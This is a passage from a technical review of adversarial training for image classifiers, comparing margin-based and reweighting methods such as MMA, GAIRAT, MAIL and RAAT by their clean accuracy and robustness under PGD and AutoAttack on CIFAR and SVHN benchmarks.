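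On CIFAR-10, the policy-trained network with an $\varepsilon_{\max}$ of 10/255 is 4.9 points more accurate than the PGD-10 network on clean images and 3.7 points more accurate under PGD-10, but a point less accurate under PGD-50. On SVHN, the network with an $\varepsilon_{\max}$ of 8/255 gains 3.1 points on clean images but loses 13.8 under PGD-50, a poor tradeoff for anyone who needs robustness. The next section examines why accuracy falls so far as the attacks get longer.

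FGSM with GradAlign is the most informative baseline, because it uses the same gradient direction and penalty and differs mainly in moving every image the full 8/255. Stopping near the boundary raised clean accuracy by 5.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on SVHN. It didn't reduce accuracy under PGD-10, but it reduced accuracy under PGD-50 by 4.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on SVHN. So marginal examples seem to protect clean accuracy here but reduce robustness somewhat. FGSM with a smaller fixed ε might similarly raise clean accuracy and lower robustness without any search, but Nie and colleagues did not include that baseline.

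### Errors in the comparison with MMA training

Nie and colleagues also compare their method with MMA training and conclude that theirs performs similarly with far less training. They say that their method converges in 40 epochs and that MMA training needs 50,000 epochs. The MMA paper gives 50,000 training steps, not epochs. Each step uses 128 of the 45,000 training images, so MMA training takes about 142 epochs, 3.6 times the 40 reported for their method.

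The policy method still takes less computation. By the pass counts above, which exclude any policy training, MMA training needs roughly six to eight times as many passes as the policy method. But most of that difference comes from the number of epochs, which may have little to do with the search. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained their PGD-10 networks in only 30 epochs, using the same kind of cyclic learning rate as Nie and colleagues.

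The other error is in how Nie and colleagues list an MMA network, with a maximum perturbation of 20/255 and a clean accuracy of 84.36%. In the MMA paper, the network with that accuracy has a $d_{\max}$ of 32/255, and the one with 20/255 has an accuracy of 86.56%, so the row is probably mislabelled. In Nie and colleagues' tests, the listed network had 51.69% accuracy under PGD-50, which is 1.9 points higher than their best network, but its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

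The policy-trained networks would compare less favorably with the real 20/255 network, whose clean accuracy is 0.8 points higher than that of the best policy-trained network. When Ding and colleagues attacked their networks directly at 8/255, the 20/255 network had 48.74% accuracy and the 32/255 network had 50.20%. If this 1.5-point gap were the same under PGD-50, the 20/255 network would have about 50.2% accuracy, close to the policy-trained network's 49.78%. However, the MMA networks are wide ResNets, so some of their accuracy may come from the architecture.

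### A network that sets the whole attack

*LAS-AT* (2022) describes a later method that also learns perturbation sizes. Its strategy network takes the image itself as input and sets the step size, number of steps and maximum perturbation of a PGD attack. The settings for a given image change during training as the classifier becomes more robust.

This avoids two limits of the earlier policy. The strategy network can distinguish images that have the same class probabilities, and PGD computes a new direction at each step instead of following one line. But the method doesn't search for marginal examples, because its attacks are designed to raise the loss as far as the chosen settings allow and don't stop at the boundary.

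## Whether robustness is kept under stronger attacks

Testing whether a training method keeps robustness requires a fixed attack, a fixed perturbation size and a network to compare against. The choice of network matters because adversarial training with a smaller fixed ε also raises clean accuracy. Training one network at each ε from zero to 8/255 and attacking them all at 8/255 gives a curve of robust accuracy against clean accuracy. A marginal method improves on fixed-ε training only if its network lies above this curve, meaning it is more robust than a fixed-ε network with the same clean accuracy. If its network lies on the curve, the method has only traded robustness for accuracy, and if it lies below, a smaller fixed ε would have worked better.

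### IAAT against the ε curve

Balaji and colleagues ran this test for IAAT, with and without the warm-up, and both versions lay above the curve. They used PGD-100 from five random starting points and PGD-1000 from two. The wide ResNet trained with IAAT had almost the same accuracy under both attacks (46.50% and 46.54%), so running PGD for longer would probably not lower it much further.

They also varied the perturbation size of the test attack and compared IAAT with networks trained at 2/255 and 8/255. IAAT was slightly less robust than the 2/255 network against small perturbations, but they report that it beat both networks against larger perturbations. That can't be true of all their IAAT networks, because their IAAT ResNet-18 was 1.2 points behind the fixed-ε version at 8/255.

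The test doesn't show whether PGD attacks both kinds of network equally well. If PGD misses more adversarial examples on IAAT networks than on fixed-ε networks, IAAT's real lead over the curve is smaller than measured.

### How PGD misses adversarial examples

The earlier example with three classes shows how a long attack can fail. The input is $(0, 0)$, and at a point $(a, b)$ the correct class leads the second class by $2 - a - b$ and the third by $4 - 4a + 4b$. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.75, the point $(0.75, -0.75)$ is an adversarial example, because the third class leads the correct class by 2 there.

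PGD on the cross-entropy loss never finds this adversarial example when it starts from the original input. The second class influences the gradient more, so PGD raises both $a$ and $b$ until it reaches the corner $(0.75, 0.75)$, where the correct class still leads by 0.5. The loss is 0.49 in that corner and 2.14 at the adversarial example, but every small step that the limit allows from the corner lowers the loss, so PGD stays there however many steps it takes. PGD would reach the adversarial example from about 42% of random starting points, though the share could be far smaller in an image with thousands of dimensions. An attack aimed at the third class raises $a$ and lowers $b$ from the start, and reaches the boundary after a shift of 0.5.

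AutoAttack includes such targeted attacks. Its four parts are:

- **Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss.** It starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when too few recent steps have raised the loss, then continues from the best image so far.
- **Targeted Auto-PGD.** It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, using a different loss.
- **Targeted FAB.** It looks for the nearest boundary with each of nine wrong classes.
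- **Square Attack.** It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradients.

For a target class $t$, the loss in the second attack is

$$-\frac{g_y - g_t}{g_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(g_{(3)} + g_{(4)}\big)}$$

where $g_{(1)}$ is the highest score, $g_{(3)}$ the third highest and $g_{(4)}$ the fourth. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves the ratio unchanged, so a network can't weaken this attack just by scaling up its scores.

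Attacks on the cross-entropy loss lack this protection. On the network whose measured accuracy roughly halved under the full set of attacks, the gradient of that loss was exactly zero for almost every colour value. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

### MMA training under AutoAttack

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The table gives the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 scores at about 8/255 along with the robust accuracy each method's developers reported. In the network names, the first number is the depth and the second is the width.

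| Training method | Wide ResNet | Clean accuracy | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 34-10 | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 28-4 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 41.44% |
| TRADES | 34-10 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 53.08% |
| Friendly TRADES | 34-10 | 84.52% | 57.12% | 53.51% |
| Kim and Wang | 34-10 | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% |

The reported figures for PGD and MMA training were nearly equal, but under AutoAttack the MMA network is 2.6 points less robust than the PGD network. Its clean accuracy is also 2.8 points lower. The MMA network is much narrower, which may account for part of both gaps.

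Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss left the MMA network with 50.12% accuracy, almost the same as the 50.20% that Ding and colleagues measured with direct PGD attacks, so a better step size made little difference. An untargeted version of the new loss left 50.26%. Targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered this to 41.74%, while the same change lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by less than two points. The untargeted attacks therefore seem to have missed most of the remaining adversarial examples because they moved towards other classes, as in the three-class example. MMA training's search is untargeted, so it may leave the boundaries with some classes close to the image. But PGD training is untargeted too, so this can't fully explain why the MMA network lost more accuracy.

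Ding and colleagues checked their networks with SPSA, an attack that needs no gradients. On the first 100 test images, it never succeeded where PGD had failed. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a gradient-free attack can be too weak to find adversarial examples that exist. Square Attack, which also needs no gradients, left the MMA network with 55.53% accuracy when used alone.

MMA training's other results held up much better. On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy only from 66.18% to 66.09%. On MNIST with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, it lowered it from 92.59% to 91.40%. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 88.50% and had slightly lower clean accuracy, so MMA training seems to have improved both measures on MNIST.

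Wang and colleagues compare MMA and PGD training on the same architecture, a PreActResNet-18. Their PGD entry also uses weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training. The robust accuracies in the table are measured under AutoAttack.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | 85.50% | 37.20% | 60.60% | 18.40% |
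| PGD with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | 57.26% | 25.83% |

On CIFAR-10, MMA training is 2.0 points ahead in clean accuracy and 12.7 points behind in robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it is 3.3 points ahead and 7.4 points behind. Wang and colleagues took the scores from earlier papers and their own reproductions, so the training recipes differ. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that basic settings such as weight decay and batch size can outweigh the gains from the methods. Weight averaging also explains part of the gap, since a ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained with PGD alone had 46.74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 25.02% on CIFAR-100.

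The comparison includes no networks trained at smaller values of ε, but a mixture of two networks can serve as a crude substitute. Suppose a program sends each image at random to either an ordinary network or the weight-averaged one. Balaji and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 had 94.21% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so sending it 18.7% of the images would give the mixture the same clean accuracy as MMA training, 85.50%. Even if every attack on the ordinary network succeeded, the mixture's robust accuracy would average at least 81.3% of 49.89%, or 40.6%, compared with 37.20% for MMA training. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives 20.9%, compared with 18.40% for MMA training.

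A well-chosen smaller ε should do at least as well as this mixture, so MMA training probably lies below the accuracy-robustness curve for PGD with weight averaging. Without weight averaging, the mixture would have a robust accuracy of 36.1% on CIFAR-10, slightly less than MMA training, and 19.5% on CIFAR-100, slightly more. For the ℓ∞ norm on these photographs, MMA training therefore seems to lose too much robustness for the accuracy it gains.

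### Robustness averaged over many sizes

MMA training aims to enlarge the average margin, so testing it only at 8/255 may be unfair. The MMA network with a $d_{\max}$ of 32/255 scored 22.51% on Ding and colleagues' average over eight perturbation sizes, compared with 20.03% for PGD training at 8/255. It was behind at 4/255 but ahead at 12/255 and every larger size. Someone who doesn't know how large the attacks will be might reasonably prefer it.

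But TRADES averaged 23.65% with slightly higher clean accuracy, so MMA training was not the best choice even by this measure. PGD training at 16/255 averaged 23.21%, though with much lower clean accuracy. All these averages come from PGD attacks, including some made for other networks. At 8/255, the MMA network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 5.7 points lower than reported, a drop more than twice its average lead over PGD training. Whether that lead is real depends on how many adversarial examples PGD missed for each network at the other sizes.

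### Methods that stop the attack early

The friendly training network on RobustBench is probably the TRADES version trained at 16/255. It has the same architecture as that version, and its clean accuracy of 84.52% is close to the 84.39% that Zhang and colleagues reported.

Robust accuracy was 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 for friendly TRADES and 3.5 points lower for ordinary TRADES, so there is no sign that PGD-20 overstates robustness more for friendly training. Early stopping made little difference at this setting, with friendly TRADES 0.4 points more robust than ordinary TRADES and 0.4 points less accurate on clean images.

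The result for the version trained at 8/255 is more interesting because it had higher clean accuracy than TRADES and nearly equal accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack. RobustBench has no entry for this version. For the two TRADES networks in the table, accuracy under AutoAttack was within 1.4 points of accuracy under Carlini-Wagner. If the gap is similar for the 8/255 version, it probably kept most of its robustness and made a small real gain. Friendly training without TRADES also has no AutoAttack score on the leaderboard.

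A closely related method, adversarial training with early stopping (ATES), reached 86.84% clean accuracy and 50.72% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet-34-10. That is no better than the wide ResNet-28-10 that Wang and colleagues trained with ordinary PGD, which reached 87.49% and 50.96%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists ATES at 62.82% and 24.57%, while the PGD network of Wang and colleagues reached 59.95% and 27.27%. ATES seems to trade 2.7 points of robustness for 2.9 points of clean accuracy there.

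Kim and Wang's loss limit fared much worse. AutoAttack cut the reported robust accuracy of a 2019 version from 57.23% to 34.22%. The cross-entropy attack alone left 56.64%, so a developer who tested only with that loss would have missed the drop. The network is 4.4 points more accurate on clean images than Mądry and colleagues' network but 9.8 points less robust.

### Methods without an AutoAttack score

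RobustBench has no entries for IAAT, IMA training or the learned search, so the case for each depends on its developers' own tests.

IAAT has the best case for a real gain because it beat the ε curve under PGD, where its wide ResNet was 1.7 points more robust than the fixed-ε network. But stronger attacks could reverse that result. The MMA network's accuracy was 8.7 points lower under the full AutoAttack than under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack alone, while the gap for PGD training was 0.7 points. If IAAT's wide ResNet had MMA's gap and the fixed-ε network had PGD training's, IAAT's would be about six points less robust. Nothing shows that IAAT has this problem, but its PGD results can't rule it out. On CIFAR-100, IAAT's ResNet-18 lost robustness even under PGD, so it gained clean accuracy at least partly by giving up robustness.

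IMA training's CIFAR-10 results use the ℓ2 norm. Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss made little difference to attacks in that norm, so IMA's PGD scores may be more reliable than ℓ∞ ones. But IMA's lead over MMA training depended on the value of MMA's $d_{\max}$, so the comparison is clearer evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness than of an overall improvement.

Lengthening the attack from PGD-10 to PGD-50 was enough to reveal a loss of robustness with the learned search. A likely reason is that the search's network trained only on points along a single gradient direction, while a longer attack can keep changing direction.

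### Current leading scores

As of April 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It is a very large wide ResNet (94-16) trained with 300 million synthetic images. The CIFAR-100 leader, trained with 50 million synthetic images, had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% under AutoAttack. Of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries, friendly training ranked 64th and MMA training 84th.

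AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. The second network on the CIFAR-10 list had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, so it ranks below the leader. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) invites such adapted attacks so that new defences don't become tuned to AutoAttack.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors recognize nearly all the images it alters. This objection is relevant to a system that includes a detector, but robust accuracy measures whether the classifier itself resists the altered images.

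Some of the progress since friendly training came without synthetic images or a larger network. Another wide ResNet-34-10, trained with a newer augmentation strategy and no extra or synthetic images, reached 88.71% clean accuracy and 57.81% under AutoAttack, both more than four points above friendly TRADES.

Margin-based training can also score much higher with synthetic data. The method of Xu and colleagues, which uses points on a softened decision boundary, reached 93.69% clean accuracy and 63.89% under AutoAttack with a wide ResNet-28-10 and 10 million synthetic images. Another method reached 92.44% and 67.31% with the same architecture and 20 million synthetic images, so the margin-based network was 1.3 points more accurate on clean images but 3.4 points less robust.

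## How hard to train on images near the boundary

Marginal examples shorten perturbations most for training images near the decision boundary, so training demands less robustness on those images. If an image has a margin of 1/255, stopping at the boundary shortens an 8/255 perturbation to 1/255. If the margin is 7/255, the perturbation shortens only to 7/255. MMA training and IAAT also demand less robustness on near-boundary images, while other methods give these images more weight.

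### More weight near the boundary

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) introduced GAIRAT in *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*. It attacks every image at the full ε but gives some images more weight in the loss. Several of these researchers had also worked on friendly training, which is less demanding on those same images.

The researchers argue that a network has limited capacity and should use it on the images that help place the boundary. To resist attacks, a network has to fit the whole neighbourhood of each image, and in their experiments even large networks still made errors on attacked training images after 100 epochs. Late in training, the network classifies most attacked images correctly, and these are so numerous that they can outweigh the few it still gets wrong. The researchers attribute the decline in robustness on test images when training goes on too long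 to this imbalance.

Capacity may not be the main limit on CIFAR-10, though, because the PGD-trained network of Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues fit its training images far better than it generalized to test images.

GAIRAT estimates an image's distance from the boundary by κ, the number of PGD steps it takes to fool the network. For an image that the network already misclassifies, κ is 0, and for one that withstands the whole attack, it is the maximum, $K$. The weight is

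$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)\Big)$$

The constant λ shifts the weights, and a very large λ makes them all equal. The program then divides each weight by the total for the batch. Before that division, with $K = 10$ and λ = 0, an image that the model misclassifies after one PGD step has a weight of 0.9997, one that takes five steps has 0.5, and one that is still classified correctly after all ten has 0.00005. The first counts about 22,000 times as much as the last, so the safest images have almost no effect on training. The ResNet-18 experiments used equal weights for the first 30 epochs and this weighting afterward.

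Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, also favour near-boundary images but object to counting steps, because the count can take only a few values and depends on the attack. In one of their examples, PGD stalled at about step 14 and had not fooled the network after 50 steps, while a version with momentum and an adjustable step size succeeded at step 15. GAIRAT would have treated this image as one of the safest. It would make the same mistake in the earlier three-class example, where PGD gets stuck in a corner.

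Their method, MAIL, uses the confidence gap $c$ instead, usually measured on the attacked image:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma (c - \beta)}}$$

Here γ sets how steeply the weight falls as the gap grows, and β is the gap at which the weight is one half. In the version built on PGD training, γ is 10 and β is −0.5. An image that the attack leaves exactly on the boundary gets a weight of 0.007, while one driven far enough past it that the gap is close to −1 gets 0.993. This version therefore puts most of its weight on examples far past the boundary, the kind that marginal methods try to avoid. In the version built on TRADES, γ is 2 and β is 0, so the weights range only from 0.12 to 0.88.

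The gap takes continuous values, which solves the first problem with step counts. It only partly solves the second, because the gap on an attacked image still depends on the attack.

### Scores under stronger attacks

The MAIL experiments compared both sides of the dispute using the same training setup. The table shows averages over five runs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with all attacks at 8/255.

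| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.86% | 48.91% | 51.61% | 44.90% |
| GAIRAT | 83.22% | 54.81% | 39.86% | 33.35% |
| MAIL | 84.52% | 55.25% | 48.88% | 44.22% |
| Friendly | 87.97% | 46.78% | 49.92% | 43.90% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 52.30% | 48.10% |
| MAIL with TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 52.89% | 50.60% |

GAIRAT is 5.9 points better than PGD training under PGD-100 but 11.6 points worse under AutoAttack. A likely reason is that GAIRAT gives almost no weight to images on which PGD can't fool the network, so training does little to protect those images from other attacks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT doesn't perform equally well against every attack.

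Friendly training has 3.1 points higher clean accuracy than PGD training and 1.0 point lower accuracy under AutoAttack. In this comparison, training less hard on near-boundary images reduced robustness much less than giving them extra weight, as GAIRAT does.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang et al., 2026) also reports low scores for the weighting methods. With a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT has 37.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and MAIL has 39.60%, compared with 49.89% for PGD training with weight averaging. Their clean accuracy is lower too, 78.70% and 79.50% compared with 83.50%. But the training recipes differ, and MMA training, which demands less on images near the boundary, has slightly lower robust accuracy still, so the low scores don't settle which approach is right.

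Milder weights seem to do better. MAIL raised the AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES by 2.5 points but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.2. ARoW, by Yang, Kong and Kim, multiplies the stability term in TRADES by $2(1 - p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class on the attacked image, so the weight is never more than 2. With a wide ResNet-34-10, ARoW reached 87.65% clean accuracy and 55.15% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES. It also used softened labels, which may explain part of the gain. In the same experiments, GAIRAT had 67.27% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 46.41% under AutoAttack.

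### Helper examples

Adversarial training can also push the boundary further out than robustness at ε requires. *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) finds that this happens along some adversarial directions and attributes the loss of clean accuracy to it. Liang and colleagues give the same explanation.

Their remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), keeps the full perturbation δ but adds a second example twice as far out, at $x + 2\delta$. The loss for one image is

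$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma\, L(x + 2\delta,\, \hat{y})$$

The first two terms come from TRADES. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predictions on the original and attacked images differ. λ and γ are weights. The label $\hat{y}$ is the class that a normally trained network predicts for $x + \delta$, which is often wrong.

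In the earlier example with a bird at 0 and a deer at 10, an attack with an ε of 4 moves the bird to 4, and the helper example is at 8. An ordinary network with its boundary at 2 labels the point at 4 "deer", so the helper is also labelled "deer". Training now favours "bird" at 4 and "deer" at 8, which encourages a boundary between them. HAT therefore limits the margin beyond ε, whereas marginal examples relax what training requires within ε. Hameed and Buesser also call their boundary examples "helpers", but theirs lie within ε and keep the original label.

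HAT's advantage varies between datasets. On CIFAR-10, Yang, Kong and Kim measured 86.98% clean accuracy and 54.63% under AutoAttack for HAT, 1.1 and 0.3 points above TRADES. On CIFAR-100, HAT was 0.4 points more robust than TRADES but 1.8 points less accurate on clean images. *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters* (2023) lists HAT at only 51.75% under AutoAttack for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, so the training recipe can matter more than the choice between HAT and TRADES. For a ResNet-18, the paper lists HAT at 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% under AutoAttack.

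### Changing the perturbation near the boundary

Wang and colleagues tested how much near-boundary images contribute to robustness. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with PGD at ε = 8/255, leaving misclassified images unaltered, as MMA training does. They counted a correctly classified image as near-boundary if an attack limited to 0.8/255, a tenth of ε, could make the network misclassify it.

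They then changed the perturbation limit for one group at a time. In one pair of runs, they lowered the limit for near-boundary images to 0.8/255 or zero and kept it at 8/255 for the rest. In the other pair, they reversed the two groups.

When the researchers used smaller perturbations on the near-boundary images, robustness hardly changed, but clean accuracy varied, and a suitable small perturbation improved it. Using smaller perturbations on the other images greatly reduced robustness. The researchers conclude that full perturbations on near-boundary images act mostly as noise, complicating the boundary without teaching the network anything that helps on new images.

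The 0.8/255 limit turns images near the boundary into marginal examples, because the attack can reach the boundary but go at most 0.8/255 past it. The experiment therefore tests marginal examples only for the images closest to the boundary.

However, the two groups probably differ greatly in size. About 3.5 in 100 test images would have a margin below 0.8/255, while more than 80 in 100 would be in the other group. This estimate is based on the accuracy of Ding and colleagues' PGD network on clean images and at 4/255, and assumes that margins between 0 and 4/255 are evenly spread. The shares may differ on training images, but easing the larger group would still change far more of the training. A fairer control would ease as many images as the smaller group contains, chosen at random from the rest.

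The change in clean accuracy is more surprising for such a small group. But Wang and colleagues show its size only in charts. In their main experiments, the clean accuracy of PGD training had a spread of 0.23 points over three runs, so a small difference could be due to chance.

### RAAT and its interpolation term

Wang and colleagues built the finding into a method called robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT). For each image, RAAT first runs an attack limited to 0.8/255. If this attack fools the network, RAAT trains the network on the altered image. Otherwise, it trains the network on an example from the full attack at 8/255.

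RAAT also adds a term for images that the network classifies correctly. The program makes two random versions of the photograph, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by cropping and flipping it, and attacks them to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. The term is

$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(p\big(\beta x_1' + (1-\beta)x_2'\big)\,\Big\|\,\beta\, p(x_1) + (1-\beta)\,p(x_2)\Big)$$

where β is a random share between 0 and 1, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose that the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 on one unaltered version and 0.7 on the other. With β = 0.5, its target for an equal blend of the two attacked versions is 0.8.

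The term is meant to make the network's internal response change in proportion to the input, instead of staying constant up to the boundary and then jumping. Wang and colleagues prove that it penalizes curvature in the network's output, but their proof lets the perturbation shrink to zero, so it gives no guarantee for perturbations of size 8/255.

The next table shows their ResNet-18 results, averaged over three runs. Each pair gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet. Cons-AT, an earlier method, trains the model to make similar predictions on two attacked versions of the same image but doesn't weaken the perturbation for images near the boundary.

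| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% | 46.32% / 17.07% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 46.54% / 17.60% |
| RAAT | 83.69% / 47.94% | 58.53% / 25.65% | 46.77% / 17.88% |

RAAT had higher clean accuracy and robustness than PGD training on all three datasets. With a wide ResNet-28-10, it was still 0.5 to 1.3 points more robust, but its clean accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets was nearly the same.

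Most of the gain may have little to do with near-boundary images. On CIFAR-10, Cons-AT already improves on PGD training by 0.50 points in clean accuracy and 0.98 points in robustness. RAAT adds only another 0.27 and 0.22 points, about as much as the results vary between runs.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues tested the two parts of RAAT separately and found that each raised both clean and robust accuracy, which is evidence that smaller perturbations help even without the interpolation term. But the training loss, as they write it, also makes training easier on misclassified images, because these are still misclassified after the weak attack. In a network with 83% accuracy, misclassified images would outnumber near-boundary ones by about five to one, so easier training on them could account for much of the benefit. The first experiment avoided this problem by leaving misclassified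 images unaltered.

### RPAT and smoother scores

Two of the RAAT researchers, Wang and Liu (2025), had already questioned the usual view of hard images in their paper *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*. They measured how much an attack changes a ResNet-18's scores on CIFAR-10. In an ordinarily trained network under random noise, the scores changed more on images the network got wrong than on those it got right. In a PGD-trained network under PGD-20, they changed less on the images it got wrong.

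They infer that the network learns these images too well during adversarial training, which makes its scores so insensitive to the perturbation that the perturbation can't help improve the boundary. But a small change in the scores doesn't show that the network was trained harder on those images. The network may give weak scores to unclear photographs with or without an attack, and weak scores have less room to change.

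Their method, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), keeps the usual attack and adds a term that makes the scores change evenly between the original image and the attacked one:

$$\lVert h(x + \alpha\delta) - h(x) \rVert = \alpha\, \lVert h(x + \delta) - h(x) \rVert \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in [0, 1]$$

Here $h$ is the network's internal response or its scores. Halfway along the perturbation, $h$ should have changed by half of its total change. RPAT does not shorten the perturbation for images near the boundary or give those images more weight.

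In the 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, RPAT has 82.27% clean accuracy and 50.75% accuracy under AutoAttack. ReBAT, which rebalances the strength of the attack and the training, has 82.09% and 50.72%, so RPAT's lead is negligible. A version of RAAT built on ReBAT reaches 82.76% and 51.65%. This gain is clearer, but the method again combines the smaller perturbations with the interpolation term.

### Easing a few images or many

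Judging from the near-boundary experiment, training less hard on only the images closest to the boundary probably reduces robustness very little. That inference doesn't extend to every marginal method, because stopping at the boundary for all images with a margin below ε means training less hard on many more of them. In Ding and colleagues' PGD network, about 39% of test images were correctly classified but not robust at 8/255, roughly eleven times the estimated share with a margin below 0.8/255.

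Stopping at the boundary would shorten the perturbation of most of these images by less than the experiment did. If their margins are evenly spread, the average reduction would be 4/255, compared with 7.2/255 for each near-boundary image in the experiment. The total reduction over all images would still be about six times as large. Robustness fell by one point in friendly training, which suggests that shortening the perturbations of this many images can reduce it, though only modestly.

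The near-boundary experiment covers one dataset, one architecture and mainly one threshold. RAAT's results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet don't isolate the effect of the smaller perturbations, because those runs also use the interpolation term. Wang and colleagues varied the threshold on CIFAR-10 and found that it affected both clean and robust accuracy. But in RAAT the threshold also sets the perturbation size for the eased images, so raising it eases more images but eases each one less. To find where easing starts to reduce robustness, an experiment would have to raise the threshold from 0.8/255 towards 8/255 while still stopping each selected image's perturbation at the boundary.
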